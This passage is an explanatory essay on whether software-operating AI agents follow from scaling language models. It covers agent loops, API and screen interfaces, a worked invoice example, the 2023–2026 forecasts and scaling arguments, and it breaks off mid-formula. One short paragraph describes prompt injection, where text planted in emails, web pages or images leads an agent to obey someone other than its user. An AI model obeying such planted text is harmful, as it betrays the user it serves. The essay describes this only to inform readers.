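# Whether AI agents that operate third-party software follow from scaling language models

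## What the claim says and how software agents work

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It observes the state of some software, chooses an action, sees the result and repeats the process until it stops. Many of the chores people would like to give an agent, such as answering email or paying bills, involve third-party software, meaning programs and websites not built by the agent's developer and mostly designed for human users. Since 2023 forecasters have disputed whether language models would gain the ability to do these chores more or less automatically as developers made the models larger. This claim is loose enough to mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

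### Pretraining, scaling and practice

During pretraining, developers feed a language model a very large body of text and other data, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next token. The data include many web pages, software manuals and forum answers about which menu to open. But at this stage the model only predicts records that others left, and doesn't operate software itself or see the results.

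Scaling means increasing model size, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. People who use the word alone usually mean scaling pretraining. Developers can also scale later stages, and much of the dispute depends on which stage someone means.

Agentic training is a later stage in which the model trains on multi-step tasks with tools or software. The model can learn from demonstrations by imitating recorded sequences of screens and actions. It can also learn by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. It makes these attempts in an environment, a copy of some software that is reset after each one. The reward is verifiable if a program can determine it by checking whether the final state is correct, without a person grading the attempts. "Fine-tuning" is the broader term for any training after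 pretraining, including quite small amounts.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) classifies 87 agents from the research literature of 2018 to 2024 by how they learned. It distinguishes general pretraining, learning in a particular software environment, and learning from the instructions and examples in a prompt, which is lost when the task ends. The most common combination in the sample was pretraining plus prompting, with no practice in the software.

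### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other code to operate software. This code, called the harness, supplies the model's tools, memory and action format and carries out the actions the model proposes. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the model and the harness together as the agent.

In the notation of Sager and colleagues, the computer at step *t* is in a state *s*ₜ, of which the agent receives only a partial view, the observation *o*ₜ. A screenshot, for instance, shows the program in the foreground and none of the others that are running. Given the user's instruction *i* and the history *h*ₜ of earlier observations and actions, the agent picks its next action according to

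*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i*, *h*ₜ),

where π, the policy, assigns a probability to each possible action. The action changes the state, the harness returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or hits a step limit.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, gives an example. The developer's program sends the model an instruction and a list of 17 permitted actions, such as `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type` and `scroll`. The model returns structured text that specifies an action, such as a left click at the point 512 pixels across and 742 down. The program performs the action on a machine it controls, sends back the result and calls the model again. If the model returns several actions at once, the program runs them in order, stops at the first failure and reports which ones it skipped. The loop ends when the model returns no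 action.

The history has to fit into the context window, the text and images a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so a task that needs a hundred screenshots uses 100,000 to 180,000 tokens for the images alone. Harnesses therefore often discard old screenshots. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, let screenshots accumulate to twenty and then drop the oldest ten. This saves money, at the risk of discarding something the agent needs later.

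Most of the agents that Sager and colleagues reviewed also simplify the loop by looking at the screen only after they have acted, as if nothing could change before their next action. But in real software, a new email can arrive while the agent is deciding what to do about the last one.

### Three ways to operate someone else's software

The tidiest way for an agent to operate software is through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a program's developer publishes for other programs to call. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of creating a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An agent can do this with a single API call, but through the screen it has to open the calendar, find the day, fill in the fields and press save. API calls are fast and efficient, and the developer can secure each command separately. However, an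 agent can do only what the developer has chosen to expose, and many mobile apps expose very little because their makers want to keep control of their own systems.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard by which software offers such commands to agents as a list of tools, and the list can depend on the permissions the user has granted. Google runs an MCP server for Gmail that lets agents search mail, retrieve conversations, create drafts and apply labels. An agent limited to those tools can write a reply but cannot send it. Whether this limit is a defect or a sensible precaution depends on how much one trusts the agent, but Google chose it, and scaling the model does not remove it.

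The second route uses a page's underlying structure. A browser holds each web page as code (HTML) and also keeps an accessibility tree, a text outline of the headings, fields and buttons that screen readers for blind users rely on. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model receives this outline as lines of text with a label for each element, such as `button "Search" [ref_4]`, and acts by naming the label. A label still works if the button moves down the page, and reading the outline often takes fewer tokens than reading a screenshot. Sager and colleagues also point out that pretraining data are full of HTML, so a model already has a general understanding of it before any practice, which bears directly on the scaling question. But some pages draw their contents as a picture or embed them from another site, and then the outline may contain nothing useful. On desktop computers the equivalent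 structure is often incomplete, especially for older programs.

The third route is computer use, in which the agent operates software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. It can reach almost anything a person can, including old and proprietary programs that offer no API. But according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), what a click does depends on things like which window has focus, how the windows are arranged and whether a notification has just appeared. The agent also has to look at the screen again for each small step, and the model has to say exactly where to click, which leading models could not do for some years. When Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noted that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models had been unable to give coordinates on a screenshot. Researchers had worked around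 this by drawing numbered boxes over the buttons and asking the model for a number.

In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues judged screens the less reliable interface for agents because layouts change and errors accumulate over many steps. In November 2026, however, Aggarwal and Welleck wrote that the strongest agents perform about equally well through either interface, although speed and cost may still differ.

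Agents can combine the routes, and they can also write code instead of issuing actions one at a time. OpenAI recommends writing code in its developer documentation for GPT-6 Astra, where the model writes a short script that moves the mouse or fills in a form, so one reply can contain a whole loop of actions.

All of these routes are vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone other than its user. The text can arrive in an email, on a web page or inside an image. Anthropic says it has trained its models to resist such text, but warns that they still sometimes obey it.

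### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest invoice from a supplier, Harlow Print, in a Gmail mailbox and enter it in an accounting program. The agent can reach the mailbox through an API, but it can use the accounting program only through its on-screen interface.

| Step | What the model receives | What the model emits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request and the list of tools | `search_threads`, with the query "Harlow Print invoice" |
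| 2 | Two conversations, each with an ID, a subject line and a snippet | `get_thread`, with the ID of the newer one |
| 3 | The full message: invoice 3107, $228.99, due 3 February 2027 | `screenshot` |
| 4 | A picture of the accounting program's start page | A click at (84, 310), on "Bills", then `screenshot` |
| 5 | A picture of the list of bills, with no number 3107 in it | A click at (1130, 96), on "New bill", then `screenshot` |
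| 6 | A picture of an empty form | Clicks and typing for supplier, number, amount and due date ("02/03/2027"), then `screenshot` |
| 7 | The completed form, with the due date displayed as 2 March 2027 | A click on the date field, the date again with the day first, then `screenshot` |
| 8 | The corrected form | A click on "Save", then `screenshot` |
| 9 | The list of bills, now with number 3107 | A message to the user and no further action |

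Step 2 is necessary because a search does not return the full text of messages, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. A careless agent fails at step 7. The program read the date day-first and accepted it without an error, so the only sign of trouble was on the screen. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes continues without checking that an action worked, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step.

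If the accounting program showed its form in a browser, the model could receive lines like `textbox "Due date" [ref_6]` and set the value by label, without coordinates. The result of an action also comes back as text. In an example from Playwright, a browser-automation tool, the model types "Buy groceries" into a to-do page and gets back an outline with a new list item and the words "1 item left". An API shortens the second half of the job further. BILL, whose software handles companies' bills, accepts a single request containing the supplier, due date, amount and invoice number. But it identifies the supplier by a code, which the agent may need another call to look up, and someone must already have given the harness the access keys.

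Pretraining plausibly teaches much of what an agent needs to operate software. From enough text, a model can learn what an invoice is and that entering one twice is bad. ICLR Blogposts' *Computer Use Survey* makes the same point about booking flights, where an agent needs the common sense not to buy a $10,000 ticket. It is less clear that text teaches a model to click accurately on a small field or to recheck a form that seems finished.

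### What counts as success

Tests usually score agents on the state in which they leave the software. Xu and colleagues cite a test on Android phones in which a messaging task counts as complete only if the phone's database contains the intended message, regardless of whether the agent reports sending it.

Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every check on the final state passes. Partial score is the average share of checks passed per task, including unfinished tasks. If the invoice task had five checks (supplier, number, amount, due date, no duplicate) and the agent missed only the due date in step 7, the task would count as 0.8 in the partial score and 0 in binary completion. Binary completion is closer to what a bookkeeper cares about, but partial score shows progress earlier.

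A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon at that rate still fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

### Three readings of the claim

"Agents that operate third-party software follow from scaling" can mean any of the following.

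1. Larger pretraining alone is enough. Someone still has to write the few lines of code that pass observations in and carry actions out, but the model needs no training on software tasks and no elaborate harness.
2. Larger pretraining plus light fine-tuning and a harness is enough. The fine-tuning teaches the action format and some conventions, and the amount stays small however capable the agent becomes.
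3. Agents follow only if practice in software is scaled too. Pretraining supplies a starting point, and agentic training has to grow along with it.

Reading 1 would be doubtful if a series of models differed only in pretraining, ran in the same bare loop, and scored near zero on software tasks while their scores on text tasks kept rising. One model's failure would not refute it, since a defender can always say that a larger model would succeed. A clean test is also hard to run, because the models that companies sell have had some further training.

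It would be evidence against reading 2 if, with the harness and the small amount of fine-tuning held fixed, the gains from enlarging the model levelled off well short of dependable work, while extra practice kept improving the same model. It would also be evidence against reading 2 if a small, heavily practised model beat a much larger, lightly tuned one, though this evidence is weaker if the test uses programs that the small model practised on.

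Aggarwal and Welleck's account of recent progress fits reading 3. They attribute better computer use to developers training models to locate things on the screen, then building environments for reinforcement learning at scale, and then working on speed. Reading 3 would be wrong if a lightly tuned model matched heavily practised ones on software new to all of them, because practice would then be unnecessary. It would also be wrong if practice were not enough, so that agents kept improving on the programs they trained on but not on unfamiliar ones, however much practice developers added. Since third-party software is mostly unfamiliar, that second result would count against the whole idea that such agents follow from scaling, whichever stage developers scale.

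All three readings are about what agents can do. Low adoption is poor evidence against any of them, because an agent that can enter the invoice may still go unused if it is slow or expensive, or if the software's owner blocks it.

Rising scores across commercial releases are also poor evidence for choosing between readings 2 and 3. A new release can combine more pretraining, more agentic training and a better harness, and according to the survey on ICLR Blogposts, companies have not published how they fine-tune the models behind their agent products or what data they use. Distinguishing the two readings requires experiments that change one of these factors and hold the others constant.

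## Forecasts of AI assistants, what happened, and the explanations offered

Forecasters took positions on this before anyone had run such experiments. *AI Timelines*, which Habryka published in November 2023, is a three-hour written conversation between Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. They mainly discussed when AI systems could replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median answer was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. A fully remote job consists largely of operating software that someone else built, so all three were also indirectly forecasting when agents could do that.

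### What the forecasters disagreed about

Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from models in which the date of advanced AI depends on how much computing power it needs and when developers will have that much. These models treat a better algorithm as reducing the computing power needed, so "scaling" in this sense covers almost any technical progress. Cotra added that she and Kokotajlo were more specifically picturing "agents built from LLMs [large language models], more or less."

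They differed over how much developers would have to add to pretraining. Kokotajlo thought that most of the training could consist of very short prediction tasks, with long tasks as a "cherry on top". He guessed that 100 million examples of tasks lasting a million seconds (about eleven and a half days), or fewer, would probably be enough to go with 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment. If a short example covers about a second, 100 million long tasks contain as much experience as all the short ones together. His guess would then imply agentic training on an enormous scale rather than light fine-tuning, even though there is only one long example for every million short ones.

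Cotra agreed that language models plus tinkering had become the default route, but she thought models were poor at learning new things from their context window and weren't getting much better at it. She connected this weakness with tests by the evaluation group ARC Evals, in which agents "fell over" on chores such as setting up Bitcoin wallets. She expected developers to work around it by training models on the exact tasks they wanted done. The resulting system would be like a grizzly bear with an instinct for catching salmon, very good at its own job but slow to learn another. Of the three readings of the scaling claim, her view is closest to the one in which practice has to grow along with pretraining.

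Erdil gave about a 50% chance that a model based on computing power captured most of what mattered. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to human-level AI and fell back on much longer timescales. In his median world, single AI companies might be earning around $30 billion a year by 2033, while their systems still lost coherence over long chains of thought and had "bizarre failure modes". He agreed that he would move his timelines substantially towards Cotra's if, in 2025, he saw an AI trained on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels become decent at its first first-person shooter after about an hour of play. An agent using an unfamiliar accounting program faces much the same problem as one playing an unfamiliar kind of game.

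Language-model products had already fallen short of what two of them expected. Cotra said the products of 2023 had reached the level she had naively pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo conceded that he had underestimated the tedious engineering involved, which the three called "schlep". He now thought that schlep and a lack of conviction at the AI companies, more than computing power, might well be the bottleneck for the next five years.

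### A scenario in six stages

Towards the end, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the following three years. For each stage, every participant estimated how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if they had seen that stage happen. AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means AI that matches people across intellectual work.

| Stage | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
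| Start | | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1, early 2024 | A bigger model than GPT-4 takes in screenshots and puts out keystrokes and mouse clicks | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2, mid-2024 | Its developer fine-tunes it into a general-purpose assistant that can work in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3, early 2025 | A still bigger model runs in a better harness and plays some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
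| 4, mid-2025 | The model trains continually on customers' tasks, and millions of people give it their passwords and life admin | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5, early 2026 | The next model does nearly all the AI research at its own developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6, late 2026 | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A larger model that could emit mouse clicks would have moved Cotra's estimate by eight points and left the other two unchanged. The dependable assistant of stage 4 would have moved Cotra's estimate by 25 points and Kokotajlo's by 20, and doubled Erdil's. Even the forecaster with the shortest timeline assumed that the assistant would need a great deal of practice as well as a larger model. In this scenario, the developer trains it on "tons of data" for assistant work at stage 2, and by stage 4 it is learning from the successes and failures of a huge customer base.

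Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and ran about a year ahead of his median forecast at the time.

### How the 2023 forecasts fared

In early 2025, Cotra reviewed her expectations in a comment under the dialogue Habryka had published. Around the time of that conversation, she had begun funding new tests for agents, with tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected agents to take two to three years to master these tests, but they seemed on course to take one to one and a half years, with the faster progress mainly on self-contained programming tasks.

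Another commenter disputed the speed, citing a joint evaluation by government AI safety institutes that used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Models had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that had taken people more than 40 minutes. A reply pointed out that the human times probably came from the fastest professional teams, so an ordinary security worker might need far longer.

Cotra's other expectation had failed. She had "definitely expected" a product that could book flights, reserve restaurants and shop for simple goods well enough for her to use it. She thought it would arrive together with agents that could do half-hour coding tasks, and before agents could do ones longer than an hour. Agents could now do the longer coding tasks, but she still had no such assistant.

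Cotra took the missing assistant as some evidence for longer timelines, and said her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's if it had arrived along with the fast coding progress. Kokotajlo thought the absence of useful assistants in 2024 meant very little. He had never expected them more than a year or two before superintelligence, because a company with a popular, working assistant should soon be able to build a version that speeds up its own research. Erdil shortened his median forecast for remote jobs from 40 years to 30. He said reasoning had improved faster than he expected, while agency and coherence over long contexts were still roughly on trend.

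In 2026 Kokotajlo reviewed his scenario and judged that the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months late, except that models did not yet learn continually from their work. Someone objected that giving an agent one's passwords and life admin was common among programmers but perhaps not among other people, and Kokotajlo agreed that stage 3 was arguably the better description. Erdil thought he must have had something more impressive in mind when he gave his 30% for stage 4, and placed the world at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in late 2023. One commenter suggested that the scenario fits well with all its waiting times multiplied by 1.7.

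The first stage, identifying where to click on a screenshot, is the easiest to date. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this in October 2024, at least six months later than the first quarter of 2024, when the scenario had placed it. The participants could not agree on whether the assistant had arrived, a disagreement one of them had predicted during the original conversation.

### Public forecasts in 2025 and 2026

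*AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* recounts that by the end of 2024 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their first agents were imminent. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we may see the first" agents "join the workforce" that year, according to a *New Yorker* article by Cal Newport. Very little could falsify that forecast. More boldly, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling out online forms and booking restaurants, and added "no question".

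OpenAI released a product of that kind, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes one case in which the agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Weil was roughly right that the product would exist but overestimated how well it would work.

A forecast published in April 2025 was much closer. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a possible path to superhuman AI month by month. It predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a budget spreadsheet, and that these agents would struggle to get widespread use. It also predicted that specialised coding and research agents would meanwhile start to change their professions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo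 (2026) marked the prediction about assistants correct and the one about coding agents fairly accurate. They were grading their own work, but Newport's reporting supports their grade for assistants. The 2025 forecasters also had more evidence than those of 2023, because OpenAI had already released an earlier agent called Operator.

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed speaking of the "Decade of the Agent" instead of the year of the agent. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that agents "just don't work" because they lack intelligence, can't do computer use, and don't remember what they are told, and that fixing this would take about a decade. Willison agreed that agents capable of replacing employees were not coming in 2025, but said that very good coding agents already existed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*,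 thought a decade seemed like an eternity, unless Karpathy meant agents that were essentially AGI.

Scores on OSWorld, a set of automatically checked tasks on a desktop computer, rose faster in 2025 than most forecasters had predicted. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was 24.5% when a survey asked people to predict what it would be at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. A group of ten forecasters in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* came closer, with 70.8%.

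*Checking in on AI-2027 (2025)* reports that on 3 October 2025 Agent S3, a harness that the company Simular built around GPT-5, passed the OSWorld score that the AI 2027 scenario projected for August. Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task and picked among them, which cannot easily be done in real use, such as when an agent works in a user's only mailbox. The score also came from a revised version of the test, OSWorld-Verified, and readers disagreed about whether it was comparable with the original, which the scenario had used.

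The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has publicly revised forecasts more than once. In June 2025, Patel (2025) reported that two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, expected reliable computer use by the end of 2026. They expected an agent to do a person's taxes by going through email, shopping orders and chat messages, requesting missing invoices, asking about doubtful expenses and filing the return. Patel bet against this and gave even odds that an agent would do a small business's taxes end to end by 2028. Patel compared the state of computer use in 2025 to that of language at the time of GPT-2, four years before GPT-4.

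Kokotajlo replied that he expected comparable ability in about early 2028, so they hardly differed on taxes. They disagreed about when AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. Patel gave even odds of this by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up AI research first and the missing abilities to follow quickly.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The main reason for the change was progress in mathematics, where models that could barely do school competition problems in 2024 were solving famous open problems two years later. Patel argued that AI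 research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas on problems whose solutions can be checked. As evidence that AI development had already begun to speed up, Patel cited a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the rate of a year earlier.

None of this evidence is about assistants. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits them at work. Patel called it "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar jobs. Patel had come to accept the order of events that Kokotajlo defended in 2025, in which AI automates research before it handles ordinary jobs.

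Erdil moved in the same direction, but less far. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded with Kokotajlo and published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, 14 years away. In 2023, his median for a somewhat easier question had been 40 years away. He also expected that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. Whether that would pass his 2023 test depends on how much the AI had practised on similar games.

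### What a forecast record can show

A record like this can show whether someone judged the pace of progress well. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the speed in AI 2027, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. At those speeds, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months in reality. The multiplier of 1.7 for the 2023 scenario corresponds to a speed of 59%. Kokotajlo's scenarios have therefore been too fast by a fairly steady, modest factor, while Erdil's 2023 expectations were too slow.

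Kokotajlo offered an explanation for errors of this kind in 2023, in reply to Cotra and Erdil, who thought his timetable left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect even when you allow for the law. He answered that the law applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, not to forecasts that extend a trend. The later results fit this only in part. His step-by-step scenarios ran late, and the OSWorld forecasts were too low. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects, AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also guessed too high on that test.

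It is harder to infer from a good forecasting record that the forecaster's theory is correct. Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 people in the survey on 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is a good result, but the 40 people ahead of him may have held quite different views about scaling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, subject experts and forecasters with proven records did about equally well, so the results give little reason to follow one group over the other.

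The dates are weak evidence about causes, since the forecasts above rarely separate the effect of a larger model from that of more practice or a better harness. The order in which abilities arrived is more informative. If larger models improved all agent work together, agents should not have managed hour-long programming tasks before they could book a flight, which takes a person a few minutes. Something must favour programming. Programs are text, and a computer can often test them, which gives developers a verifiable reward. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering (SWE), describes two successive generations of coding models that beat expectations on tasks that are easy and cheap to check. But programmers also build the agents and are quick to try them, so the order alone does not show which of these advantages mattered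 most.

### Explanations for the slow start

In an online discussion in December 2024, people who had tried to build agents were already offering explanations. One observed that the user of a chat program corrects its errors by rereading the answer, asking again and ignoring the nonsense. An agent working alone lacks this correction, and having several models check each other soon becomes expensive. Another had used a home-made agent about five times a week for six months, mostly for small command-line jobs, and guessed that large companies saw too small a market for such a product. A third wondered whether people were avoiding agents because they seemed dangerous.

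Some blame the language models themselves. Marcus, in *AI agents hype versus reality redux*, argues that nobody can build reliable agents without solving hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things with confidence, and that no principled solution exists. Newport quotes him as saying that the technology behind these agents would never deliver what companies promised, a much stronger claim than Karpathy's estimate of a decade. *Agents Are Not Enough* (2024) examines why earlier generations of software agents failed and concludes that generative AI alone is not enough to make the new generation succeed.

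The other explanations are more compatible with quick progress. Mowshowitz thought that context and specific difficulties, especially details of computer use, were holding agents back more than intelligence was, and that much of this looked quickly solvable if someone did the work. Cotra had expected regulation and worries about publicity to slow releases.

The table pairs each explanation with one named proponent, or two where it has two parts, and a prediction that the other explanations do not obviously share. The predictions are inferences from the explanations, and most proponents did not state them in this form.

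| Why agents were slow to arrive | Proponent | What one would then expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Models err too often | Marcus | Agents fail more as tasks get longer, even in familiar software with complete instructions |
| Too little recorded software use to learn from | The start-up Mechanize, quoted by Patel | A model that does a job well through text commands does it badly through the screen, until it gets more recordings or practice |
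| No knowledge of the user | Mowshowitz | The same agent passes tests that state everything it needs and fails in a real person's accounts, and a file of background facts closes most of the gap |
| No learning on the job | Patel | An agent does a new employee's work on the first day and is no better after a hundred repetitions |
| Little developer effort or demand | Kokotajlo, in 2023 | A determined team gets a good assistant out of an existing model by ordinary engineering |
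| Danger and liability | Cotra, in 2023 | Companies have agents that work well internally and hold them back or restrict them for the public |
| Cost and blocked access | Kokotajlo and colleagues on cost, Zhang and colleagues on access | Agents succeed on copies of websites but meet blocks on the live ones, or work well and go unused until the price falls |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some are hard to distinguish even in principle. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies building environments that teach models to navigate a browser or use Excel. Patel takes this as a sign that models cannot learn on the job, since an AI that learned as people do would not need its developer to train it on each program in advance. But the same supply chain would also be expected if developers were making up for a shortage of recorded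 software use, or if they had simply started putting in the effort.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel in June 2025 that current models learn worse than people because they are worse at judging whether they did something well and get less out of each experience. He saw both as differences of degree that were shrinking. An agent that cannot judge its own work will also leave more mistakes uncorrected, so the first weakness would cause both poor learning and more errors. Greenblatt thought that something other than learning on the job was the limit for most useful tasks at the time. In autonomous software engineering, for example, models could not match a person who had three hours, typically because they were bad agents or generally confused.

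Some of the explanations can be ruled out for ChatGPT agent's failure to operate the drop-down menu. Knowing more about the user would not have helped, and neither price nor legal concerns stopped it. Too little practice with such menus would explain the failure, and so would a general tendency to make errors and not recover from them. The absence of Cotra's flight-booking assistant is much harder to explain, because any of the seven reasons could account for a product that nobody offers.

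## Theoretical arguments about scaling and multi-step action

The absence of an assistant that books flights is hard to interpret partly because people disagree about whether anyone should have expected one. There are several theoretical arguments on this question, based either on how language models learn or on calculations about long tasks.

### What predicting text teaches

The most direct argument that pretraining can produce agents starts with the people who wrote the training text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, treats a document as the work of an author who has beliefs and desires, forms an intention about what to communicate, and writes accordingly. A language model receives only the words, but to predict the next ones well, it has to represent, at least implicitly, what the author believed and wanted. If a forum post is about getting a refund from an airline,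 the next sentence depends on what the traveller wants and what they have already tried.

Pretraining data come from many authors, so on this account the model has no fixed beliefs or desires of its own. The text in the context window narrows down which hypothetical author's writing the model should continue. A developer could therefore make an agent by filling the context with what a careful assistant would have written so far and having the harness carry out whatever the model predicts that assistant would do next. Larger models predict text better, so they should also get better at continuing the work of people with goals.

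The argument from scaling is weakest where it moves from writing text to operating software. A model can predict what a traveller would post about a refund without knowing how the airline's form reacts when someone leaves a field blank. A model that predicts well will also predict more mistakes when its context is full of them, because the author of that context is most likely someone who makes mistakes.

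The sceptical essay *A Bear Case*, from early 2025, replies that if language models had any latent capacity for autonomous action, even a crude loop would have brought it out. Programmers had built such loops in early 2023 with AutoGPT, a program that made a model set its own subtasks and call itself repeatedly. Their failure is decent evidence about the models of 2023 but weaker evidence about larger ones, since an ability can be improving while still too unreliable to complete a long task. The essay also predicts that reinforcement learning will make models reliable only in fixed environments, but adds that this might not hold if AI solves mathematics. By November 2026 AI was solving famous open problems, so the prediction deserves less weight than it did.

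Andreas's account supports reading 1, that larger pretraining is enough. It supports reading 2 about as well, because light fine-tuning could determine which kind of author the model imitates without having to teach it much about the world.

### Slow feedback

According to the horizon-length hypothesis, the longer it takes to find out whether an action worked, the more training a skill needs. The dialogue Habryka published contrasts balancing a broom on one end, where feedback arrives in less than a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. In a 2020 report quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, Cotra had more exactly defined a task's "effective horizon length" as the amount of data, in seconds of experience, that a model must process to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Delayed feedback and rare or noisy rewards increase this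 amount.

The difficulty is in assigning credit. If an agent takes a hundred actions before it learns the result, training has to adjust all hundred, although most of them may have made no difference. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, derived the effect for a simplified case. To reach a given level of performance at horizon *h*, a model needs a number of training samples *N* that grows roughly as

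*N*(*h*) = *a* + *b* · *h*,

where *a* is the cost of learning the task with immediate feedback and *b* · *h* is the extra cost of not knowing which action earned the reward. They tested this on networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with an artificial horizon of 1 to 256 steps. The formula fitted well, though less so at short horizons and for larger models.

Once *b* · *h* dominates, doubling the horizon doubles the computing power that goes with each size of model but doesn't change the exponent of the scaling law. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) concludes that the length of an agent's practice attempts should fit its current competence. In the digits experiment, however, no action affected what came next and the network had nothing to explore. Hilton and colleagues were also unsure whether *a* ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

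Kokotajlo proposed a "cherry on top" of long tasks in answer to this hypothesis. If all 100 trillion of his training examples lasted a million seconds each, the model would need 10²⁰ seconds of experience. If only 100 million were that long and the rest were short, it would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or 500,000 times less. The smaller amount is enough only if the short examples teach the model nearly everything, so that the long ones only have to teach it to combine what it has learned.

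AI Futures Project gives a reason to think agents could learn to handle very long tasks. People can carry out a twenty-year project without having practised on others of that length, because they know how to divide the work into stages, remember what they have done, and regroup when a plan fails. If agents picked up these general skills, going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks might take less new learning than going from one second to one day. Without them, learning long tasks looks impractical, since a billion practice games of a ten-hour video game would take ten billion hours.

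Ordinary software gives feedback at different speeds. In an accounting program, a click usually shows its effect within a second and a saved invoice appears in the list within a minute, but a wrong due date may go unnoticed until the supplier complains. The hypothesis therefore predicts that agents will learn to operate the software long before they learn to keep good accounts.

If the hypothesis is right, it weakens readings 1 and 2 for long tasks, because the amount of practice needed grows with the delay. Kokotajlo's mixture also includes a lot of practice on long tasks, so both positions in this dispute fit reading 3 better.

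### How errors accumulate

However developers train an agent, a longer task gives it more chances to fail. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Two steps succeed with probability *p* × *p*, three with *p* × *p* × *p*, and *n* steps with

P(*n*) = *p*ⁿ.

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.99, an agent completes a 30-step task 74% of the time and a 318-step task 4% of the time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

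An agent is much more likely to succeed if it can repair its mistakes. If it catches and fixes a share *r* of them, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.8, that chance is 0.2% instead of 1%, and the agent completes the 318-step task 53% of the time. In the dialogue Habryka published, Kokotajlo thought that agents needed to notice and recover from errors more than they needed to avoid them. The calculation assumes that every error can be reversed without extra work, which may be true of a mistyped date but not of an email sent to the wrong customer.

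One can also turn the formula round and ask how long a task can be before success falls to some level *s*. Solving *p*ⁿ = *s* for *n* gives

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

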